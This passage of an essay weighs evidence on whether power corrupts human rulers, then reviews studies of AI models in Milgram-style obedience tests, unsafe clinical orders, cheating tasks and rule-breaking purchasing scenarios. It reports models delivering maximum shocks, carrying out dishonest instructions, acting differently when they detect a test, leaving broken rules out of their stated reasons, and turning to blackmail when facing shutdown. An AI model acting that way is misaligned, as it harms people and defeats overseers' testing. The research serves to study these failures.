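A ruler with 5,000 backers may also find it cheaper to build roads and run honest courts, which please all of them, than to bribe each one. A ruler with 100 backers has little reason to do this. He can neglect everyone else as long as they don't rebel, and his backers will help him crush a rebellion because they would lose their places too. If a kind-hearted ruler spent the backers' money on the poor, a rival could promise to return it to the backers.

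Bueno de Mesquita's favourite example is Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. In Belgium he needed the support of a parliament and a growing electorate, and his governments restricted child labour and gave all men the vote. From 1885 he was also the absolute ruler of the Congo, where his agents took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands to make people collect rubber. Millions died. Leopold was the same man in both countries, so his character alone can't explain the difference. But the comparison is imperfect, because a man of his time may have cared less about Africans than about Belgians under any constitution.

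The Ottoman sultans are perhaps a cleaner case. For generations, any son of a sultan could claim the throne, and the winner usually had his brothers killed before they could do the same to him. When Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had 19 brothers strangled. In the 17th century the dynasty began to pass the throne to the oldest male relative and to confine the other princes in the palace. Sultans then killed their brothers much less often, although they still came from the same family.

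The theory works less well for rulers who killed people they needed. Between 1975 and 1979, Pol Pot's government caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people in Cambodia, a country of fewer than 8 million. Many of the dead were farm workers who fed the regime. It is hard to see how their deaths helped Pol Pot stay in power, which he lost within four years of taking it.

### Does power change people?

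Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, thought he had seen power ruin someone. As a boy he was sent to Baltimore to live with Sophia Auld, who had never had a slave before. She was kind to him and began teaching him to read. Her husband told her to stop, and in time she became even more determined than he was to keep Douglass from books. In his *Narrative* (1845), Douglass blamed "the fatal poison of irresponsible power" for the change. He had known her before and after it, as few observers of tyrants have. But she was also obeying her husband and fitting in with slave-owning neighbours, so power may not have been the only cause.

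Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of power by assigning it at random. In many experiments, they only asked people to remember having it. One group wrote about a time when they had power over somebody, another wrote about a time when somebody had power over them, and then both did the same task. In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, people who had written about having power were more likely to forget that a colleague lacked information they had themselves. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment at about 20 universities and online, with some 3,000 people, and found essentially no effect. A 2010 experiment on "power posing", with 42 people, reported that standing in an expansive posture changed their hormones and made them take more risks. A repeat with 200 people found neither effect, and Dana Carney, who led the original, has since said she doesn't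 believe the effects of power posing are real.

These failures tell us little about real power, because remembering a week as shift manager is not much like having control over someone. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students actual control over other students' money. In their first experiment, they randomly appointed 162 leaders, who could leave the payments as they were, give up a little so that followers got more, or take extra money at the followers' expense. Taking extra always reduced the total, because followers lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some had a fourth option that let them take three times as much.

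An estimated 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options took money. Adding followers or a fourth option raised this to about 60 percent, and adding both raised it to 78 percent. The leaders sat in the same room as their victims, though nobody knew which leader was theirs or which followers they led.

The second experiment lasted 15 rounds and began with a question about what a responsible leader should do. Only 4 percent of the future leaders said that such a leader should take the money. In the last ten rounds, 47 percent of the low-power leaders who had rejected taking the money never took it, compared with only 19 percent of the leaders who had also rejected it but then received more followers and, later, the extra option.

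The students' scores on a personality test of honesty predicted who would take money at the start. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honest leaders resisted the effect of extra power any better than the others, though their sample of 168 leaders may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that such a pattern occurs because power makes people with high testosterone feel more entitled.

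It's less clear that power changed anybody's character in these experiments. A low-power leader who took an extra dollar cost one person $1.20. A leader with three followers could take the same dollar by costing each of them only 40 cents, which may have felt less mean. The fourth option offered him three dollars a round, and a person whose values never changed might refuse to rob somebody for one dollar but agree for three. So the experiments are good evidence that ordinary people behave worse when they have more power, but weaker evidence that they become worse people. The distinction matters to anyone hoping that a ruler might go back to being decent after stepping down.

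### Who gets power?

Outside the laboratory, rulers aren't chosen at random, so a cruel dictator may have been cruel long before he took over. The best evidence on whether such people are more likely to gain power comes from ordinary workplaces. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 studies of psychopathic traits and leadership, and Medical Xpress (2018) reported that people with such traits were only somewhat more likely to become leaders. According to the abstract, which Medical Brief reprinted, the link was weak and positive for men and mostly absent for women. Men with these traits were also rated slightly better as leaders, while women were rated worse.

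Landay and Harms think it unlikely that the average chief executive is a psychopath. They are more worried that organisations don't screen out psychopathic men at all. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were also more likely to become leaders, an advantage explained by their being outgoing, but were no better at leading. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes work in which people with more psychopathic traits did their jobs worse and did more harm at work. A company can fire such a person if it notices, but a country may not be able to remove a president for life.

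Even a slight advantage in promotion can add up over a long career. Suppose that 1.2 percent of people are psychopaths and that each promotion multiplies their odds, relative to everyone else, by 1.3. After six promotions their odds are 4.8 times higher (1.3 to the sixth power), and they make up about 5.5 percent of those who remain. This assumes that the advantage is the same at every step, which nobody has shown. It might grow in a violent revolution, where scruples can get a person killed, or disappear in a party that promotes dull and obedient men.

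*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) looks for ways to keep people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits from power. Althaus and Baumann point out that dictators with these traits took part in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and they fear what such people could do with advanced technology. Their argument requires only a few such people to become rulers, because one Hitler or Stalin can do more harm than thousands of ordinary criminals. But studying only the rulers responsible for catastrophes can't show how dangerous the traits are. We would also need to know how many narcissistic rulers did nothing especially terrible.

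The diagnoses are also doubtful. Clinicians have trouble scoring remorse even in prisoners they interview in person, and nobody can interview Stalin. His biographers know about the terror, so they are likely to treat it as a sign that he lacked remorse. It would then be circular to say that he ordered the terror because he lacked remorse.

Living politicians are not much easier to judge from a distance. In 1964 an American magazine asked psychiatrists whether the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. Almost 1,200 of the roughly 2,400 who replied said no, though hardly any had met him. The American Psychiatric Association later told its members to stop diagnosing public figures they had not examined. Some long-distance judgments do turn out to be right. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer told American intelligence that the most plausible outcome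 was that Hitler would kill himself, as he did in 1945.

Remarks from before a ruler had much power are more useful, because the ruler's later crimes and years in office can't have influenced them. In January 1923 the dying Lenin urged his party to remove Stalin as general secretary because he was too rude. Lenin saw that something was wrong, but his complaint could have described a poor chairman as well as a future mass murderer.

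### People who got power by birth

Studying hereditary monarchs avoids some of these problems. Most of them inherited the throne without having to want power or fight for it, though the Ottoman princes who had to outfight their brothers are a clear exception. Monarchs still aren't a random sample, because they grew up in palaces among people who bowed to them. But if European heirs were otherwise like the general population, we would expect only about four psychopaths among 339 of them.

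*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies whether the person on the throne made any difference, using data on 339 rulers from 13 states between the 10th and 18th centuries. In the early 1900s, a biologist named Frederick Adams Woods had rated 123 of them as clearly capable, 128 as clearly incapable and 88 as neither. He also graded how well each state did during each reign.

Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding as a cause of kings' ability that was unrelated to how their kingdoms were doing. They needed one because someone who knew that a kingdom had flourished might well decide that its king had been clever. Royal families married their cousins and nieces for centuries without knowing that this harmed their children's minds. Charles II of Spain was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister, and did not talk until he was 4 or walk until he was 8. Spain declined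 under him, and did well later under Charles III, whose parents were only distant cousins.

Across all the states, a ruler one standard deviation more capable than another expanded his territory by about 16 percent more and its urban population by 14 percent more. Capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. A ruler's ability had this effect only where he was largely free to act, and made almost no difference where a parliament or something similar seriously limited his power.

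Woods deliberately left moral traits out of his grades for ability, so this isn't evidence about cruelty. A ruler can also do well on these measures by being cruel, since conquered land counts as a success however he took it. Peter the Great won Russia a Baltic coastline, and he also had his son tortured, and the son then died in prison. The cleverer kings may have been kinder, or they may just have been better at getting what they wanted.

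But the result about parliaments probably applies to more than intelligence. If limits on a king stop his stupidity from affecting the country, they should do much the same for his cruelty. Without those limits, a great deal depends on the character of whichever child happens to inherit the throne.

### How often autocrats kill

Researchers usually count mass killings by country or episode, not by ruler, so the share of autocrats who ordered one is hard to establish. Barbara Harff, in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), looked at 126 cases of state failure, such as revolutions and civil wars, between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, or 28 percent, the authorities went on to commit genocide or exterminate political opponents. The risk was about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies. Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino used a looser definition, a state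 deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians, and found just over 100 episodes since 1945.

If roughly 500 autocrats held power over those decades, these counts suggest that between 7 and 20 percent of them presided over a mass killing. The estimate is very rough because some rulers were responsible for more than one episode, some episodes continued under several rulers, and elected governments committed a few. Still, both figures are far above the 1.2 percent of people who might be psychopaths. Either the route to power selects strongly for psychopathic traits, or many of the killers would have passed for normal in another job. Strong selection could explain the 7 percent, since the invented ladder of promotions gets fairly close to it, but could hardly explain the 20 percent.

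The same estimate implies that at least four autocrats in five didn't commit mass killings, so a forecaster who expected them from every dictator would be wrong most of the time. Many of these autocrats still tortured and jailed opponents, and some may never have faced a serious threat.

In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Erica Frantz and three co-authors studied dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 and found that repression increased as power moved from a party or an army to one man. All three explanations could account for this. A man may change when he has no colleagues to restrain him, a man who pushes his colleagues aside may already be ruthless, and he may need more force because he has fewer allies.

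Some rulers give up power. George Washington returned his commission to Congress in 1783, even though he commanded an army and Congress was weak. The king of Bhutan, who inherited nearly absolute power at 16, pushed for elections his country hadn't asked for and abdicated in 2006. These men show that people can resist the love of power, but giving it up doesn't prove that a ruler is kind. In the early 1990s, the Bhutanese king's government drove out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people. The Roman dictator Sulla gave up power and retired to the country after posting lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward.

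More rulers would probably step down if retirement were safer. A ruler who has killed his opponents has good reason to fear their relatives, so he may stay in office and keep killing long after he has stopped enjoying power.

### Chamberlain's estimate of Hitler

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had a chance to judge Hitler in person. In September 1938 Hitler, Germany's dictator, was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, where about three million Germans lived. On 15 September Chamberlain flew to Hitler's mountain retreat at Berchtesgaden, where the two men talked for almost three hours.

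In minutes excerpted in the National Archives' *Chamberlain and Hitler 1938*, Chamberlain told Hitler that many people thought he wanted to dismember Czechoslovakia, and asked whether he would be satisfied with the Sudeten Germans. Hitler replied that he did not want a lot of Czechs. He also falsely claimed that 300 Sudeten Germans had been killed, and said he would risk a world war to settle the matter soon.

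Chamberlain wrote to his sister a few days later that Hitler seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word", despite the ruthlessness in his face. Chamberlain also predicted that Hitler would agree to reasonable conditions if Britain first accepted that the Sudeten Germans could join Germany. Stanley (1938), in *Lord Stanley, U.K. Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs*, a secret cable to the Australian prime minister, reports this as Chamberlain's "estimate of Hitler's character".

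Chamberlain tested this forecast within a week. He returned to Godesberg, in Germany, with the principle accepted, and Hitler demanded more. Hitler wanted immediate possession of some districts where Germans were a minority, and he refused a non-aggression pact with Czechoslovakia until it had also satisfied its Poles and Hungarians. Yet Chamberlain came home still convinced that Hitler's aims were limited, according to the *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* (1938).

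In May 1938, Hitler signed an order stating his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by force. That September, Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, argued in an official letter that the British press should give Hitler "a chance of being a good boy". At Munich at the end of the month, Britain and France let Hitler have the Sudetenland. His troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Henderson admits in his memoir (reissued by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019) that he refused to give up hope until that day.

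Meeting Hitler may have made Chamberlain's judgment worse. The French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, had not been at the Berchtesgaden meeting. The UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1938) records him saying on 18 September that Hitler's real aim might be to dominate Central and South-Eastern Europe, and that an assurance from Hitler was therefore not enough. Some British ministers suspected the same. They were judging mostly from Hitler's record, which was better evidence than what he told Chamberlain. Hitler would have said he wanted only the Sudeten Germans whether or not he also wanted Prague, so by the rule for updating odds, his saying it should not have changed Chamberlain's mind. His new demands at Godesberg should have, because he would have been less likely to make them if he had wanted only what he first asked for.

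Other people's impressions of Hitler were no more reliable. Chamberlain told the House of Commons that the Sudeten German leader Konrad Henlein had returned from a visit to Hitler convinced that Hitler wanted a peaceful solution (Hansard, 1938), but Henlein had been taking instructions from Hitler since March.

Chamberlain also had reasons for the Munich agreement that didn't depend on trusting Hitler. General Ismay, a senior defence official, had advised the Cabinet that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months, when Britain would have stronger air defences. So the decision might be defensible even though Chamberlain badly misjudged Hitler's character. One famous failure can't show how often leaders misread each other, but it does show how an intelligent man can go wrong by assuming that another politician wants what he would want in his place, a grievance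 settled and a war avoided.

### Power without dependence

The rulers in this evidence had few legal limits on them, but their power was not fully unchecked, because they depended on helpers who could turn on them. Hitler, for example, needed generals, factory workers and train drivers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik found that insiders had removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The criminologist Manuel Eisner found that about 15 percent of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 were murdered.

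A ruler who needed nobody would have less reason to kill out of fear, but also less reason to keep anyone fed. In selectorate theory's formula, a ruler with a coalition of zero can spend all his revenue as he likes. The theory predicts rulers' behavior well because their need for supporters leaves them little choice. Without that need, their behavior would depend on what they wanted, which the theory cannot predict.

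Rulers of oil states come slightly closer to unchecked power, because a government funded by oil needs much less work and tax from its people. These rulers have behaved very differently. Qatar's royal family gives its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, while migrant construction workers have had far fewer protections. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's family has grown enormously rich from oil while most people have stayed poor. Both governments still need guards and foreign customers, which limits their power.

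Parents have almost complete power over their babies, who can't resist, reward or punish them, and most parents use it with great devotion. Humans have the same power over farm animals, and slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them after short and miserable lives. Most people who buy the meat aren't cruel and would hate to watch the slaughter, but they don't think about the animals very much.

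Neither case is a good model of a human ruler, who wouldn't love his subjects as a parent loves a child, but probably wouldn't be as indifferent to them as shoppers are to chickens. Still, both cases suggest that someone who depends on nobody will treat others according to how much he cares about them, and that others aren't safe just because he isn't cruel. We can't infer from the figure of 7 to 20 percent how many such rulers would commit mass killings. The share could be lower, because they would have less to fear, or much higher, because nobody would be able to refuse. The evidence does indicate that the ruler's character would matter more than it ever has. Character is hard to judge, though, and Chamberlain misjudged Hitler's after spending three hours with him.

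## Do AI systems share these failings, and can they be tested better than people?

Researchers can put the same offer to an AI system a thousand times, changing one word at a time, and compare the answers, which Chamberlain could not do with Hitler. Several teams have repeated Milgram's obedience experiment this way, with a language model in the volunteer's place. Some of the models gave shocks to the end, as most of Milgram's men did. If they did so for the same reasons, the woman with the keys could predict her delivery agent much as she predicts her neighbour, but the details of the experiments make that doubtful.

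### A model at the switches

In the forerunner, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, write accounts of 100 invented people taking part in Milgram's obedience experiment. A program described what the learner did, the model wrote what "Ms. Wagner" or "Mr. Lopez" did next, and the program added a prod whenever the character balked. Of the 100 characters, 75 completed the experiment. Because the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's work, Aher and colleagues also invented a study of drowsy driving, in which the volunteer has to submerge a driver to keep him awake. Again, 75 of the 100 characters completed it.

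This forecast of what people would do came much closer to Milgram's 65 percent than the Yale students' forecast had, but the students hadn't read the answer beforehand. It doesn't show what the model itself would do if someone gave it the switches.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested that. They gave the teacher's job to 11 open models, which anyone can download, in a text version with 12 switches instead of Milgram's 30. Prewritten rules supplied the lines for the learner and the experimenter. At each switch the model had to say whether it pressed or refused, and it could add a comment. The experimenter could prod the model up to five times in the whole session, which ended if the model still refused after the fifth prod.

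Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things. They either kept the model's earlier comments in the record it was given or deleted them. The last prod was either Milgram's "You have no other choice" or a threat to shut the model down. In half the versions, the program filled in every other press for the model. Each model went through each of the eight versions 30 times, for 2,640 sessions in all.

They report that most models reached or approached the last switch, which describes each model's most obedient session better than its usual one. Ten of the 11 models pressed the last switch at least once, and the other got as far as the tenth, but only 800 of the 2,640 sessions (30 percent) ended with the last switch. In the version closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no presses filled in, 65 of 330 sessions (20 percent) did. Sessions in that version reached about the seventh of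 12 switches on average, while Milgram's men reached the 27th of 30.

| Model | Pressed the last switch, comments kept (of 120) | Pressed the last switch, comments deleted (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 113 | 117 |
| Gemma 3n | 83 | 119 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small | 2 | 5 |
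| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Three models account for 615 of the 800 sessions. Size doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B are among the smallest models in the group and seldom finished. Milgram's 65 percent is at least a starting point for predicting what an unfamiliar person will do, even though the repeats ranged from 28 to 91 percent. The models' rates run from 0 to 96 percent, so knowing only that a system is a language model gives hardly any basis for a prediction.

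The software running the test also caused some of the obedience. Between 33 and 62 percent of gpt-oss-120B's answers, depending on the version, broke the required format, and the software discarded them and asked again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these answers were refusals, though they haven't confirmed it. If a model refuses four times in five and the software discards every refusal, the model will press the switch within five tries 67 percent of the time. Milgram's experimenter also kept asking, but he and the volunteer both knew that the volunteer had refused.

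### The Haifa study

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, found much more obedience. In the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, he describes 80 runs with AI agents, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79 percent of the runs, the agent went to 450 volts. When asked afterwards to judge what they had done, the agents rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood it was wrong and still obeyed.

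The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. A psychopath could also put those three shocks in the right order, since psychopaths seem to know the moral rules, and so could a volunteer who believed the research justified all three. The agents evidently have the concept of harming someone, but they may understand it without caring about it, as Carlsmith argues a model may do with honesty.

Kimi's results in the two experiments appear to conflict. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment, Kimi never pressed the last switch in 240 sessions. But if Ben-Zion's team divided its 80 runs evenly among four models, Kimi must have gone to the end at least three times, because 63 runs went to the end and the other three models had only 60 runs in total. The two teams may have used different versions of Kimi, or their set-ups may explain the difference.

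One feature of the Haifa set-up could easily have done so. When an agent refused, saying that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. Ben-Zion says they didn't tell it what to decide. But an agent that follows this instruction has to stop answering for itself and work out what a person would do, as text-davinci-002 did for Ms. Wagner, and psychology textbooks report that most people went to the end.

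### Did the models think anyone was in the next room?

Some of Milgram's volunteers doubted that the shocks were real. A model has more reason to doubt this, because it receives only text, and that text closely resembles one of the most famous experiments in psychology. A model that treats the scene as fiction may readily press the switch, since no real person would be hurt in a story.

The best evidence that many of Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real is that they sweated and trembled. Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that their models also expressed distress while complying, though they have not yet counted how often. Written distress is weaker evidence of belief, because a model that was simply continuing a story about Milgram would also write the distress as part of the story.

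Disbelief almost fully excuses a person, because a man who knew that the learner was an accountant playing a part would presumably act differently with a real victim. It excuses a model less, because a model's real work also arrives as text, and the model could mistake a real person for part of an exercise. For example, a tester might tell a model that the computer network it is attacking is simulated, but have connected the network to the internet by mistake. If the model believes the tester, it could break into a real company's systems.

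Pihlakas and Dagohoy's results may also not carry over to the systems most people use. They tested only open models, with content filters turned off, and several of these were well behind the leading models when the experiment came out.

### How much does it matter who is asking?

When Milgram let volunteers choose the voltage, 1 of 40 chose the maximum, compared with 26 of 40 who reached it under orders. If AI models obey for similar reasons, pressure from an authority should change their behaviour a great deal.

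Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, measured this with 20 models and more than ten million answers. Each case was an ordinary hospital task with a harmful option, such as proceeding without consent or agreeing to someone's request not to arrange blood tests a patient needed after discharge. The models chose among four actions, two of them unsafe. In some versions, the researchers added a line modelled on Milgram's pressures, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else was responsible.

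The models chose an unsafe action 14.3 percent of the time without added pressure and 16.0 percent of the time when a superior gave the order. With that many answers the difference is certainly not chance, but it is tiny beside Milgram's. A one-sentence reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe had a larger effect, lowering the overall rate from 16.6 to 10.1 percent. (The paper's figures don't quite fit together, since 16.6 is higher than the rate it gives for any single kind of pressure.)

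Omar and colleagues call this obedience to authority, but their results seem to show something slightly different. Even the neutral versions could contain the unsafe request, so the request worked nearly as well when it came from nobody in particular as when it came from the boss. The men in Milgram's laboratory needed the scientist present, and fewer than a quarter of them continued to the end when he left the room.

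Status has some effect on whether AI agents comply with requests they should refuse. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which one agent makes such a request of another. Agents in the lower-status role complied more often. Some of the requests were mild, such as telling a dirty joke, so this is stronger evidence of deference than of willingness to hurt anyone.

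A 2025 *Nature* study by Nils Köbis and colleagues compared people and models directly. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports that the study included 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants. People could hand a task to an agent and profit if the agent cheated. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that more than 80 percent of people cheated when they could give a machine a broad goal, and that fewer did when they had to spell out the rules. The researchers also gave fully dishonest instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which carried them out more often than human agents did.

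This is the clearest result in favour of trusting people. The human agents were strangers with no special virtue, and they refused more often than the models did. All four models are now old, and developers have had time to train later ones differently, so the size of the gap may have changed. Its direction still matters, because rulers have had to rely on helpers who might refuse, and helpers that refuse less often are a weaker check on power.

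### What a tester can do to a model

A psychologist can run Milgram's experiment on a person only once, because afterwards the person knows the shocks were fake. Nobody can find out whether the 14 men who refused would have refused again on a different day, or what single change of wording would have stopped a particular man among the 26 who finished. A tester can return an AI model to exactly the same starting state and run the test again.

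Testers can also delete a model's record of its own objections, but a psychologist can't make a volunteer forget his. When Pihlakas and Dagohoy deleted the models' earlier comments, leaving only a list of presses and refusals, DeepSeek-V3 pressed the last switch in 66 of 120 sessions, compared with 8 when its comments were left in place. This finding is useful because companies often trim an agent's record to save money, and they could keep its objections when they do.

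Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models continue whatever pattern they see in the record, so that a row of presses leads to another press. The deleted comments are better evidence for this than the versions where the program filled in every other press, because deleting comments left the number of decisions unchanged. The filled-in versions produced 459 final shocks in 1,320 sessions, compared with 341 in the rest, but they gave the model only six chances to refuse instead of 12. Fewer chances could raise the number of final shocks even if models don't continue patterns. A model that stops with a probability of 10 percent at each switch, whatever came before, will get through 12 switches 28 percent of the time and through six 53 percent of the time.

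Researchers can also look inside a model. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found internal patterns that correspond to emotion concepts and changed their strength directly. Strengthening "desperation" made a model more likely to cheat at tasks and, when it faced shutdown, to resort to blackmail. A brain scan can show that a region is active while someone watches a film of a hand in pain, but it doesn't let researchers increase that person's desperation and repeat the same situation.

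This testing is worthwhile because models differ in ways that published information about them doesn't reveal. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation in their instructions required certified suppliers, who charged almost twice as much as the cheapest uncertified ones. The models' overall compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. Neither standard safety benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

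Models also differed in what made them break the rule. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when told that the regulation "requires" certified vendors. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 percent of the time. It acted as though the fine were a price, which is how the parents at the Haifa day-care centres seem to have seen theirs. gpt-oss-120B complied every time, with or without the added information.

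Yet gpt-oss-120B pressed the last switch in Milgram's experiment in 61 of 240 sessions. A model that keeps strictly to one rule may give way under another kind of pressure. But Okamoto and colleagues found that a model's behaviour in one of their purchasing experiments predicted its behaviour in others. So a test probably predicts behaviour fairly well in similar situations and poorly in very different ones, which is roughly what psychologists found about human character.

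### When the model can tell that it is a test

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently outside it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) cites research in which models refused more often when they took a prompt for an audit and complied more often when they took it for a hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised that the situation wasn't real. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

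People also behave differently when they know that someone is judging them. The psychopathic offenders in Canada's prisons knew they were being judged at parole hearings, and they won release more often than the others. Researchers can take precautions with a model that would be hard to take with a prisoner. Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing assistant in an ordinary-looking office chat so that nothing would suggest an experiment. They could also read the models' stated reasons, and in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations the model mentioned the rule it was breaking. In the rest it did not mention the rule, and two of the models that most often left it out were among the four most compliant overall. An auditor who relied on stated reasons would therefore miss some violations by models that looked trustworthy.

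None of these methods covers the case that worried Karnofsky, a model that waits to misbehave until it really has power. But repeated tests can find a model's ordinary failures before they do harm, whereas a human employee's failures are usually discovered afterwards.

### Shared psychology, imitation or neither

Models might give shocks because they have something like our deference and our dread of making a scene, or because they learned from text in which people give shocks. Or developers may have trained them so thoroughly to follow instructions that they need neither deference nor dread to obey. A high rate of obedience is about as likely on each of these accounts, so it doesn't favor any of them. To distinguish them, we need cases where they predict different behavior.

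Bose's conformity experiment is such a case. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people had to say which of several lines matched another, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. Bose gave three models the same task, with scripted agents in place of the actors. When the prompt presented it as a routine exercise, all three models ignored the group and answered correctly. When the prompt said that the task replicated Asch's experiment, the two Llama models still did so, but gpt-oss-120B conformed 83 percent of the time. It sometimes wrote the right answer first, then overrode it.

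A person would surely be less likely to go along with the others after hearing that they were part of a famous conformity experiment. The model, however, seems to have taken the experiment's name as a description of how it should behave, or perhaps as an instruction to conform. Either way, the kind of social pressure Asch studied had no effect on it without the name.

Bose also tried to distinguish recall of the experiment from a general habit of conforming by replacing the lines with strings of invented symbols. For this comparison, the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. The larger Llama model conformed 46 percent of the time with the textbook lines but only 4 percent with the symbols, which suggests it was recalling a known result. gpt-oss-120B dropped only from 97 to 86 percent, so its conformity extended to new material.

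The findings on status look more like imitation. In *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, told Science News that models "are simply copying what's happening" in human conversations. That is plausible for deference, which is common in human writing. But imitation can't fully explain how models behave, because later training can push them away from human patterns. Aher and colleagues asked models to answer general-knowledge questions as ordinary people would. Real people's guesses for the melting point of aluminium varied widely, with a median of 240 degrees Celsius. The more advanced models had most of their simulated people give the correct answer, 660.

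Some human motives also seem to be missing where we might expect them. A threat of death would presumably make most people more obedient, but Pihlakas and Dagohoy's threat of shutdown made little difference, with 406 final shocks with the threat and 394 without it. Psychologists have offered the sunk-cost effect, the habit of carrying on because one has already invested so much, as one reason Milgram's men kept going, but Bose found no sign of it in gpt-oss-120B.

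On balance, the obedience results are poor evidence of a shared psychology. Imitation probably explains part of them, and training to follow instructions probably explains more, though the proportions must differ between models. A much better test would be to run every version of Milgram's experiment, along with new versions that can't be in any model's training data, and see whether obedience rises and falls in the same order as it did in people. If it did, a person's sense of which situations are dangerous would apply to that model too, largely regardless of how the model acquired its habits.

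Until then, the woman with the keys shouldn't try to predict her delivery agent by asking what she would do in its place. If the man with the gas company badge messages the agent to ask for her door code, she has no good way to guess whether it will comply, and that may depend on whether her software keeps a record of its doubts. But the company that sells the agent can test it with a thousand wordings of that message before she installs it, which nobody can do with her neighbour. The company's figures will be useful to her if the agent couldn't tell that the messages were a test.

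## What the failures do to the odds

The woman with the keys had to judge one neighbour and one delivery agent. A bank or a government depends on many people at once, and a company may run thousands of copies of one AI model. A risk that is small for one person can be large for a group, depending on how people got into the group and whether they tend to fail together. The calculations below use measured rates where they exist and invented numbers elsewhere.

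### One bad member or two

Psychopaths make up about 1.2 percent of the general population, by the estimate based on Hare's checklist. If someone picks 12 people at random, the chance that at least one is a psychopath is

1 − 0.988¹² ≈ 13.5%.

For 100 people it is 70 percent. If the estimate were 3.7 percent, the top of its confidence interval, the figures would be 36 and 98 percent.

The danger depends on what one person can do alone. A committee can usually outvote one ruthless member, but a nuclear plant may not survive one guard who lets attackers in. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that such measures can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. This could happen because going from 12 guards to 100 makes it much more likely that one of them has no conscience. Most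 psychopaths would never help a terrorist, though, and extra guards also stop attackers. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments are a reason to think carefully about numbers but don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards.

A two-person rule, under which two people must act together to launch a missile or open a vault, works much better against rare traits. The chance that two randomly chosen people are both psychopaths is 0.012 × 0.012, or about 1 in 7,000.

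### When the trait helps people get in

Those figures assume a random choice. Suppose instead that people with the trait are k times as likely as others to gain power. Then their share among the powerful is

0.012k ÷ (0.012k + 0.988).

If k is 10, the share is about 11 percent, and if k is 50, it is about 38 percent. With k at 10, a council of 12 has a 75 percent chance of including at least one psychopath. The chance that two key-holders are both psychopaths rises to 1 in 85, and it would be higher if one of them chose the other.

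Both values of k, 10 and 50, are invented, and the workplace evidence suggests a smaller advantage. If each promotion favoured psychopaths by 30 percent, k would reach 10 after about nine promotions and 50 after about fifteen. The 12.9 percent rate of psychopathy that Sanz-García and colleagues found in samples from organisations would fit a k of about 12, but that rate depends partly on a loose cut-off.

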